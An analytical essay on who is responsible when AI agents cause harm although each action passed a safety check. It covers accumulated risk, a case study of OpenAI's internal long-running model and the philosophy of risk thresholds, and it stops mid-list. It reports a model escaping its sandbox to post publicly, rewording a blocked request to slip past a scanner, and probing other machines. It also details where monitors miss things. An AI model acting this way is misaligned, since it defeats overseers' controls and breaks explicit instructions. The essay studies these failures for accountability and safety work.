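# Responsibility of AI developers for harms from agents whose individual actions pass safety checks

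## How harm can follow when every action was allowed

AI agents are systems that pursue a task by taking many actions with tools (running commands, editing files, sending messages, placing orders) with little or no human approval of each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them similarly and adds that they make plans and adapt when the outcome of a step is uncertain. The companies that build agents usually add safety checks, many of which examine one proposed action at a time. An agent can therefore take only actions its checks allow and still leave someone worse off by the end of a long task. Who is responsible for that harm is partly a moral question and partly a legal one, and both depend on whether one judges each action separately or the decision to put the agent to work.

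The problem is milder with a chatbot, because a person usually reads its text before anything happens. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, what it must report, whether it may hand work to other agents, or who is liable when harm occurs. A run is everything the agent does on that task from start to finish. One run may contain thousands of actions, and Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Agentic AI* that a human operator may review only a handful of them.

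### How a check on one action works

A per-action check evaluates a proposed action, using some information about it, and either allows it, blocks it or asks a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes such a check for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the network. When a command needs to go beyond those limits, the agent requests approval. A second AI model, the reviewer, receives the exact action and a condensed transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible remarks, and the relevant tool calls and results. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, the agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row interrupt the agent's work.

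Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run immediately, and developers can inspect the edits later through version control. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. This rate is a rough estimate because the sample is small.

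Human approval may be no better than an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic has a product to promote, and testers in an artificial project have less to lose than developers in their own. But testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and that decline is believable. Neither kind of check eliminates the danger. The chance of harm that remains after a check allows an action is called the action's residual risk.

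### Three meanings of "passed"

A developer who reports that every action passed its safety checks may be describing three quite different situations.

In an informed approval, the check had the relevant facts when it allowed the action, but the decision may still be wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For instance, it might recognise that a command would overwrite shared history, but wrongly treat "Clean up the PR", said about a proposed code change, as permission to do so.

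In a blind approval, the check allows an action without access to a fact it needed to judge that action. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. If an agent cancels a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer does receive tool results, so the same action could be an informed approval in one product and a blind one in the other. People also approve actions blindly. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) warned that a user may lack the context to understand what an action implies, especially when many requests arrive and each gets only a few seconds.

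In the remaining situation, which is the usual one, no check was run on the action at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. OpenAI's "effective approval rate" of 99.93% therefore mostly counts actions that no reviewer approved. The sandbox still limited what those actions could touch, but that protection came from a judgement someone had made beforehand about a whole class of actions.

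Blame depends heavily on whether the approval was informed or blind. If the check had the relevant information, the dispute is over its judgement and how much error its designer was prepared to tolerate. If it did not, the dispute is over whether the designer knew of the gap and had a good reason to leave it. Anthropic knew, and gives reasons for withholding tool results and the agent's explanations from its classifier. Tool results can carry hostile instructions, the explanations can sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and adding both made it worse at catching overreach in tests. That is a respectable defence, but Anthropic could not call a harm through this gap unforeseeable. When an action was exempt from checking, the fact that it was allowed is no evidence about its safety, and responsibility rests with whoever exempted it.

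### Risks that accumulate

Allowed actions can lead to harm by two routes. One is repetition. Let h be the residual risk of a single action. The chance that this action does no harm is 1 − h. If the actions are independent and all carry the same risk, the chance that T of them do no harm is (1 − h)^T, and the chance of at least one harm, the accumulated risk, is

1 − (1 − h)^T

Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a risk most people would accept when looking at one action alone. The chance of at least one harm is then about 1% over 100 actions, about 10% over 1,000 and about 63% over 10,000. An agent can take 10,000 actions in one long run, or a hundred copies of it can take a hundred actions each.

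Anthropic's 17% is the share of dangerous actions that get through, which is higher than h because few proposed actions are dangerous. If, for illustration, one in 1,700 proposed actions is dangerous, a check that misses 17% of those lets through one dangerous action for every 10,000 proposed. This gives the h of the example if each such action does harm. A developer can lower h by improving the check or by training the agent to propose fewer dangerous actions, and a deployer can lower T.

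The steps in a real run are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to task success and finds that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents recover from some errors and make others more likely. With SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but the rate fell to 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of that gap, since they produce both the first failure and the next. The length of a run can also do damage. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that compress the record of a long run to save space and lose the safety instructions from its start, because the compression keeps what the task needs.

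The formula can also overstate the chance of harm when failures are dependent. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent share a hidden flaw, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that it makes every copy cause harm and otherwise no harm at all. The chance of at least one harm is then 1 in 10,000 rather than 63%, but if harm occurs, it occurs 10,000 times. The average number of harms is one whether the failures are independent or shared. Anyone who judges the deployment needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

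*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows that the chance of a violation can approach certainty as dangerous opportunities accumulate, even if those opportunities are not independent. This happens when the risk at each one, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, never falls below some fixed level above zero. Only opportunities to do harm count, not turns of a conversation, so an agent that reads 5,000 harmless files has not had 5,000 such opportunities.

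### Harmless actions that combine

The other route is combined harm, which arises from several actions together although none of them would cause it alone. It can occur even when the individual actions carry no residual risk. Suppose that several clinics share a depot with 1,000 doses of a medicine, and one clinic's purchasing agent may order up to 20 doses at a time without asking anyone. The agent places 50 orders of 20 doses. The check compares each order with the limit and correctly allows it, and the next clinic finds the depot empty. No single order could have emptied a full depot, so h = 0 for each order taken alone, and the formula gives an accumulated risk of zero even though the harm was certain once the fiftieth order went through.

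Lotfi and colleagues give two examples from professional settings, neither involving an attacker. In the first, a hospital agent moves several discharges earlier. Each is medically justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation. In the second, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network shifts it away from the emergency services a little at a time. Each shift passes a local check, but eventually the services cannot recover within the required time. Different kinds of actions can also combine to cause harm. In an example from *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a banking agent is allowed to read transaction records and send email, but it leaks data when it emails the records to an outsider. Harm can also result when an agent fails to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models, which monitor agents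 for safety, mostly look for forbidden actions, so they have no action to block when an agent never carries out a duty.

The two routes call for different precautions. A more accurate check on each action reduces accumulated risk, but it would not help in the depot case, where the check was already perfectly accurate about what it tested. A running total, or more generally a monitor that follows the whole run, would help there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that acceptable steps can produce an outcome nobody would approve. For accumulated risk, the counterpart of a running total is a risk budget, which limits the total risk that the individual checks can allow.

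Monitoring a whole run for danger is hard. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,139 simulated runs that drift into danger, and marked the first warning sign in each and the point after which the harm would be irreversible. They then asked 16 AI models to stop each run between those two points and name the risk. The best model did this in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of runs before there was any sign of danger, which would mean many false alarms in practice. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better. The result still matters for responsibility, because it is harder to fault a developer for leaving out a safeguard that does not yet work. That reasoning does not apply to a cap on the number of doses, which needs no AI.

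### Developers, deployers and users

The developer is the organisation that builds and trains the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and decides which tools, limits and supervision it gets. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts that took its definitions from government standards, counts use inside an organisation as deployment, so a laboratory that runs its own agent internally is both developer and deployer. The user starts a particular run and sets its goal.

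When several parties are involved in a harm, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have denied the agent the power to spend money, and even the airline could have required a human to consent to the purchase.

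### Blame, negligence and strict liability

People are culpable when they can be morally blamed for what they did or failed to do, given what they knew or should have known. In the depot case, a manager who knew that the agent could repeat its orders without limit and that the stock was small is more to blame than one whom the depot had told that supplies were plentiful. The agent's orders are the same in both cases, so the difference in blame must come from the decision to deploy it.

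Negligence is the legal fault of failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm to someone to whom one owes that care. The injured party normally has to prove that the other party owed this duty and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused a loss. Courts judge the failure against a standard of care, which is what a reasonable and prudent party would have done in the same position. A company that knows its h and T can foresee that some harm will probably occur, even if it cannot say which action will cause it. That alone does not make the company negligent, because reasonable care does not mean zero risk and the law also considers what further precautions would have cost. The standard of care for agents is still unsettled, and Shavit and colleagues proposed their list of good practices partly to help develop one.

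Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The injured party must still show the loss and its cause and, under many product rules, a defect in the product. Good checks may fully defeat a negligence claim, but they do not by themselves defeat a strict liability claim. The rule matters most where harm followed even though everyone took reasonable care, since negligence law then leaves the loss with the victim. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but they do not recommend a legal rule to achieve this. Where strict liability requires a defect, people can still dispute whether to look for it in one action or in how the system behaves over thousands of actions.

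Four questions therefore need answers before anyone can assign responsibility for a particular harm:

1. What was checked: each action, the whole run, or only the actions that crossed some boundary?
2. What could the check see, and was the fact that mattered within its view?
3. Who decided to deploy the agent, and what did they know about its risks at the time?
4. Which rule of responsibility applied: moral blame, negligence, strict liability, or a specific legal duty?

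## OpenAI's long-running model: acceptable steps, unacceptable runs

In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had deployed a new AI model internally, withdrawn it after it misbehaved, and then restored it with new safeguards. The model could work on a single task by itself for very long periods. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and its own employees were the users, so the case doesn't involve several parties blaming one another. That leaves three decisions by OpenAI to assess: deploying the model, withdrawing it and restoring it. OpenAI knew more at each decision than at the one before, and what counted as reasonable care changed accordingly.

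### What the model did

In one internal evaluation, an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a method that improved the result significantly. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit their work publicly on GitHub. Its sandbox should have kept it from reaching GitHub, but after about an hour it found a weakness and posted the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

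This did little harm, and the contest arguably gained from it. But OpenAI could not make the method private again once others had read it, and the same would have been true of a customer's data.

In the other incident, the model was working on a problem and found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked the first attempt, the model tried again in a form the scanner would not recognise. It wrote that this was its purpose, both to the user and in its reasoning.

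The scanner incident fits well with OpenAI's point that acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The scanner looked for one kind of forbidden content and did not check the model's stated intention, which anyone reading the run could have found. The GitHub post fits less well because it was a single action that violated a plain instruction, and a check that compared the action with the instruction should have blocked it. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to make such a post impossible, but the sandbox had a hole.

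### The first use

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and its earlier models gave it some grounds for confidence because they would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction. But the new model was built to persist, and a persistent model may keep looking until it finds a flaw in the sandbox that a model that gives up easily would probably miss. Anyone who trains a model to persist therefore has a reason to inspect the sandbox again and to run tests that last as long as the intended tasks. OpenAI now says that evaluations should match real use in length, which it could have worked out beforehand from the model's purpose.

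OpenAI also knew of the general danger at about this time. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, covers some internally deployed models, specifically for the risk that they circumvent oversight. That spring, OpenAI had published work on monitoring its internal coding agents for misalignment, which means behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI does not say when it first used the long-running model, so the framework may have come slightly after that. Foreseeability in negligence usually concerns the kind of harm rather than its exact course. OpenAI had already written about this kind of harm, in which a model gets round its restrictions, though neither document would have led anyone to predict a stray post on GitHub.

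The defence of limited, monitored use is that it lets developers find failures they did not anticipate. Test conditions never fully match real ones, as OpenAI points out, so some failures will appear only when people give the system real work. It is better for these to occur while a few employees are watching than after a public release. Waiting would not have helped much either, because OpenAI built the missing evaluations from the failures.

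David Robinson, a safety lead who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, rejected iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from what goes wrong, when he resigned in autumn 2026. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that no single human error leads to catastrophe.

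His point about guaranteed failures weakens the defence but does not defeat it. A company that expects failures and means to learn from them cannot call them unforeseeable as a class, though it can still say that it kept them small. So the care required at first use was mainly to limit where a failure could spread, and here OpenAI did less well. It limited access to people inside the company, but one weakness in a sandbox let the model reach the public internet and strangers who had not agreed to take part in a test. Even so, on the published facts, the decision to use the model looks defensible despite this gap in containment.

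### The pause

After the first failures came to light, OpenAI could no longer use the excuse that its tests had missed this kind of behaviour. It suspended access to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a severe critic who blogs as thezvi, praised the pause and the candour of the report in *openai shares some alignment problems* (2026). He also quoted an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who said that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though this somewhat slowed its research. If so, the pause is better evidence of care than a precaution that didn't slow the company's work.

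OpenAI's blame depends partly on how long it kept running the model after learning of the first failure, but its account doesn't give dates for the incidents or the pause. If OpenAI paused the model within a day, it made almost all of the earlier runs without knowing about the fault. If it waited weeks, it made the later runs knowing about the fault, and would have to justify them in the same way as its decision to bring the model back.

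### The return

OpenAI made four changes before it restored limited access. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model further, especially to remember instructions over long runs, because it had found that its models remembered them less well as runs grew longer. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

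Mowshowitz objects that most of this catches misbehaviour without removing the model's motive for it. He doubts that the model had forgotten to stay inside its sandbox. The scanner incident supports him, because the model generated text saying that it was getting round a restriction, so it had not forgotten the restriction. Better memory is a more plausible remedy for the GitHub post, where the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI mentions memory only as an example of its further training, so it may have done more about motive than it describes.

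One argument in OpenAI's defense is that reasonable care does not require a model that never tries anything it shouldn't. If the sandbox contains the model and the monitor reacts in time, an attempt does little damage, and the company can use a very capable system. The argument is respectable, but it makes returning the model to use depend on how well the safeguards work, so the evidence for them has to be good.

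OpenAI's main evidence for its new safeguards comes from rerunning the model with them on in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It did not publish the number of environments, attempts, catches or misses.

This is evidence that the new safeguards worked better than the old ones on failures OpenAI already knew about. It doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work, because OpenAI chose environments where the model had gone wrong before. It is also weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original act, because the model behaves partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without an incident may mean only that the model did something else that time.

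The label "low severity" also needs care because it can describe either what happened or what the model was prepared to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have told every process it had permission to stop to shut down at once, but the command happened to time out. The monitor missed both incidents, and something else prevented the damage. Both were minor in outcome, but the shutdown command was not obviously minor as evidence of what the model was prepared to do. A decision about future runs should give weight to that evidence, because the next command may not time out.

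OpenAI adds that it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since the return began. How strongly this suggests that such circumvention is rare depends on the number of runs, which OpenAI does not give. If each run has an independent chance p of serious circumvention, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds roughly 3/n. So p could plausibly be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 clean runs, or about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. OpenAI can also count only the circumventions it notices, so the clean record depends partly on the monitor whose reliability is in question.

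None of this proves that the return was careless. Culpability depends on what OpenAI knew, and it may have had far better evidence than it released. But an outsider cannot conclude from the replay that the remaining risk was low.

### Can a monitor recognise a bad run in time?

The most important new safeguard was the monitor, and independent evidence on such monitors is mixed. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models recognise dangerous runs when the user's instructions are harmless, the tools are valid and the environment is not hostile. The danger in these runs comes from the agent's own errors, such as booking a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison, or transferring money without confirming the account.

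The benchmark holds 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. For the 536 synthetic runs, the researchers generated safe runs in 30 settings, such as banking and travel booking, then introduced errors at one to three points to make risky versions. Three people reviewed each candidate, and the researchers kept only runs that all three accepted. The other 60 runs reconstruct patterns found in audits of real office agents. Altogether, 430 runs are risky and 166 are safe, and the risky ones contain 978 marked steps where something goes wrong. Because the researchers set these proportions, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often harmless instructions lead to dangerous runs.

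When shown the complete run, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.34 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, compared with 91.04 for trained human evaluators. The published scores imply that the model flagged 350 of the 400 synthetic risky runs and 33 of the 136 safe ones.

However, judging a run after it has finished is too late to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues therefore cut each risky run off just after its first dangerous action and mixed these shortened runs with 400 harmless beginnings. The best score fell to 64.43. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only about 161 of the 400 risky cases (again calculated from the published scores), though it raised fewer false alarms. Specialised guard models, used as supplied, did worse still, and the best was right 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

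The models were also poor at identifying what had gone wrong. They had to locate the dangerous step to within three steps and choose the type of error from a list of twelve. No model scored above 38, while the human evaluators scored about 73. Under OpenAI's arrangement in July, the user decided whether an alarm was false. If the monitor can't identify the right step, the user has to search a run of many hours for the reason for the alarm, and may well just let the agent continue.

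These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's monitor. The test runs are far shorter than the work its model was built for, OpenAI may have used a stronger model, and the benchmark uses recorded runs, so it cannot show whether a live system would have stopped a run. Still, a replay that reports only how many actions the monitor caught doesn't show whether it caught them early enough. OpenAI's later replay of the July attack by its agents on the AI platform Hugging Face did include timing. The expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the point of the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was still a test on a known incident, but outsiders can use the timing to judge whether the alert came early enough.

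In August, OpenAI also described rules that send likely violations of critical security boundaries to its safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applied at first to training and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. It takes the decision away from a user who wants the task finished and makes a pause the default if the teams are unsure. However, the activity may keep running during those 30 minutes, whereas the July monitor could pause a session immediately.

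### Safety cases: judging the deployment

The evidence about sandboxes, monitors and replays has to support one overall decision, and engineers in other dangerous industries use safety cases for this purpose. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Giving the system new tools or many more users changes the context, so the developer needs to review the argument again. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the method can also inform decisions about internal deployment.

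In a safety case for bringing back the long-running model, OpenAI might have claimed that a stated number of employees could use it, with stated tools, at an acceptably low risk of serious harm. To support that claim, it would have needed to show that the model seldom tries to get round its restrictions, that the sandbox usually holds when it does, that the monitor detects a sandbox failure before the harm is irreversible, and that someone can then stop the run. Each of these claims needs evidence, and each can fail separately. OpenAI's July account has some evidence about the monitor and a little about the model's behaviour. None of the four changes it lists is a stronger sandbox, although the company presumably fixed the specific flaw. Setting out the claims this way shows where the evidence is thin, which a list of approved actions would not.

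In September OpenAI adopted the idea for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

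Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and monitor runs live with the power to pause them. For management, as Mowshowitz outlines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), OpenAI wants staff to set out their dissents in advance and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all to approve. It also wants the fullest possible account of the residual risks.

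These guidelines would not have governed the return of the long-running model, because they apply only to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI partly filled this gap in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release, and that monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools. The extra review makes sense because a safety case that holds for a sealed training environment may not hold for internal use. Employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

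A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding the risk acceptable. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, will test the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz considers the assessors' access well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The focus on attempts is welcome. Mowshowitz had criticised the September guidelines for not counting an attempt as an incident when a safeguard prevented it. If such attempts counted, the timed-out command in the July replay would have been an incident.

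A written safety case can also be used against the company that wrote it. It records which risks the developer knew of and decided to accept, so if one of them leads to harm, the developer cannot claim it was unforeseen. If the harm comes from a risk the document omits, the dispute will be over whether a careful developer would have included it. A later safety case for the long-running model would be very hard to excuse if it failed to mention escape from the sandbox.

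## The two skiers: why permissible risks do not add up to a permissible whole

A safety case judges a deployment as a whole, while a per-action check judges one action at a time. A puzzle from moral philosophy shows that the two can conflict even when they use the same limit on acceptable risk. The puzzle concerns a rule of the same form as many safety checks: an act is permissible if its chance of being a forbidden kind of act is low enough.

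Absolutist moral theories hold that certain kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. Absolutists therefore need a view about acts that might, but won't certainly, break such a prohibition. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three options. If any chance of breaking the prohibition makes an act wrong, almost nothing is permissible, because almost every act carries some tiny chance of doing so. If only certainty makes an act wrong, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is to set a threshold probability above which an act is wrong whatever its benefits.

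### Two shots at 4%

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued against the threshold with an example about skiers. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, either deliberately or unknowingly, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him dead. A person with a rifle believes that she ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. If she may shoot when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and she puts that chance at 4%, then she may shoot him.

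Now suppose a second skier on another path endangers ten other people and also has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%. That is over the limit, so the shooter may not shoot both.

These figures are only illustrative. With two equal risks p, the chance of at least one innocent victim is 2p − p², which is greater than p unless p is 0 or 1, so two risks just below any threshold will together exceed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why judging each shot separately doesn't obviously help. If the shooter is good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet, she performs a single act with a 7.8% risk, and it would be strange if she were permitted to kill them both with two bullets but not with one.

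The threshold violates Huemer's principle that if A is appropriate whether or not one does B, and B is appropriate whether or not one does A, then doing both is appropriate. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like one in which cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. The depot that ran out of medicine resembles the bomb, because the effect of the fiftieth order depended on the other 49. The skiers' case has no such interaction, so the puzzle concerns accumulated risk, not combined harm.

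### Capping the total

An obvious repair is to apply the 5% limit to the whole sequence. After shooting one skier who had a 4% chance of being innocent, the shooter could shoot the other only if that skier's chance of innocence were about 1% or less, since 0.96 × 0.99 is roughly 0.95.

Huemer uses criminal trials to show what is wrong with this. He prefers them to the skiers because many absolutists think it permissible to kill an innocent threat, but hardly anyone thinks it permissible to punish someone known to be innocent. A very cautious court system might convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, or 1 in 20,000 if the threshold is 5%. If every conviction carried that risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would still pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction, and a large country would have to close its courts.

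Counting each jury's risks separately leads to a different absurdity. One jury could convict at 95% certainty, while another would need 99% because it had already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. A defendant could reasonably object that the jurors' history has nothing to do with the evidence against him. Huemer concludes that absolutists should stop giving prohibitions infinite weight, but others have tried to defend the threshold.

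### Risks to different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the prohibition protects individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the threshold limits the risk of wronging each particular person, and that risks to different people do not add up. Each skier has a 4% chance of being wronged, and neither has a 7.8% chance. On this view, both shots are permissible whether they are fired with one bullet or two.

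This works for the skiers, but the conflict returns if two acts each impose an independent 4% risk on the same person. Huemer also raises a more damaging objection, which I adapt to the 5% limit. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 6% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of 25 cities, picked at random by a computer. Each resident of those cities has a 4% chance of dying, so the rule permits the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

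Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines a man who will release a virus if he drives to buy running shoes. The virus is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world, though each person's chance of being the victim is about 1 in 7 billion. The man clearly must not drive to the shop. It may matter morally whether a risk falls on one person or many, but spreading it across many people cannot be enough to make it acceptable.

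### Judging the series as an act

Tenenbaum rejects the idea that moral rules work by multiplying a wrong by its probability. In his view, rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and the level of risk can change which kind an act is. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts under different rules. He considers a rule that permits killing only people whom one knows to be culpable aggressors. A shooter who thinks each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent could hardly claim to know that either is culpable, so the rule would probably forbid both shots, which would remove the conflict but let twenty people die.

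The conflict reappears in longer series. A soldier may know, for each target, that this person is a culpable aggressor, and also know that in a long enough war he will eventually kill someone innocent. Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts, or a policy, can be an act in its own right. His example is a man who sometimes takes his dog to an office where one unknown colleague is allergic to it. The dog would cause a reaction only if the colleague were trapped with it in a broken lift. The man may take the dog in the lift occasionally. If he becomes the lift operator and rides with the dog all day, no single ride is riskier than before, but he may not bring the dog every day. He could call a reaction after an occasional ride a tragic coincidence, but he couldn't say that as lift operator, because a reaction was likely to happen sooner or later.

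Tenenbaum therefore accepts that permissible acts can form an impermissible series, and considers this a merit of his view. He thinks only some series are a new kind of act. Starting a war is different in kind from fighting a battle, but firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in six chambers, is no different from firing one revolver with four bullets, since the risk is about two in three either way. He gives no general test for telling such cases apart, so it is unclear whether the two shots at the skiers amount to one act with a 7.8% risk.

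### Stochastic dominance and separate choices

Any threshold also looks arbitrary, since 4% or 6% seems as defensible as 5%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a way of comparing uncertain options. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. The tails ticket therefore dominates, even though it pays nothing if the coin lands heads.

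Tarsney applies this to a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. If he made no promise, painting is worth 5 to him and the game 20. Keeping a promise is better than any such pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any other outcome. The table gives the chance that each option turns out at least as good as each level of value.

| Chance that he made the promise | Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | As good as keeping a promise |
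|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Paint | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Game | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 49% | Paint | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 49% | Game | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as good in every column and better in two, so he ought to paint. At 49%, painting no longer dominates because the game has the better chance of reaching 20, so the threshold in this simple case is 50%. It falls to 40% if there is also a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

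Tarsney admits that a 50% limit seems far too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person. He offers it as a minimum requirement, which absolutists may tighten on other grounds. His derivation doesn't support a 5% limit, and a 50% limit would permit the pair of shots, whose combined risk is 7.8%. The same puzzle arises at higher risks. If each skier had a 40% chance of being innocent, each shot would be under the 50% limit, but the pair would exceed it at 64%.

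Tarsney's solution is to assess each choice separately. On his view, a combination of choices has no risk limit of its own and is permissible if each choice is. He argues that this suits absolutism, since an absolutist would refuse to tell a lie now even to stop herself from telling five later. The shooter may therefore shoot both skiers. She may even use one bullet, because she still controls each skier's fate independently and so makes two choices with one movement.

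However, if she can only shoot both or neither, she has a single choice with a 7.8% risk, and she must let twenty people die. Tarsney concedes that this is extremely counterintuitive, but he accepts it because he thinks absolutists would otherwise have to say something worse elsewhere. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. It seems she may do so a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that works them all. But if she may also press the master button when there are no separate buttons, she may make a single decision that is almost certain to kill someone and will kill ten people on average. Allowing that is close to allowing her to kill exactly ten known people to save 10,000, which absolutists forbid. Tarsney thinks their least bad option is to let her press the master button when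 it works separate buttons, but not when there are none.

### Which absolutist theories survive

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, lists conditions that an adequate absolutist theory should meet and proves which theories can meet them. The theory must:

- give a verdict on every act;
- permit some acts that might break the prohibition;
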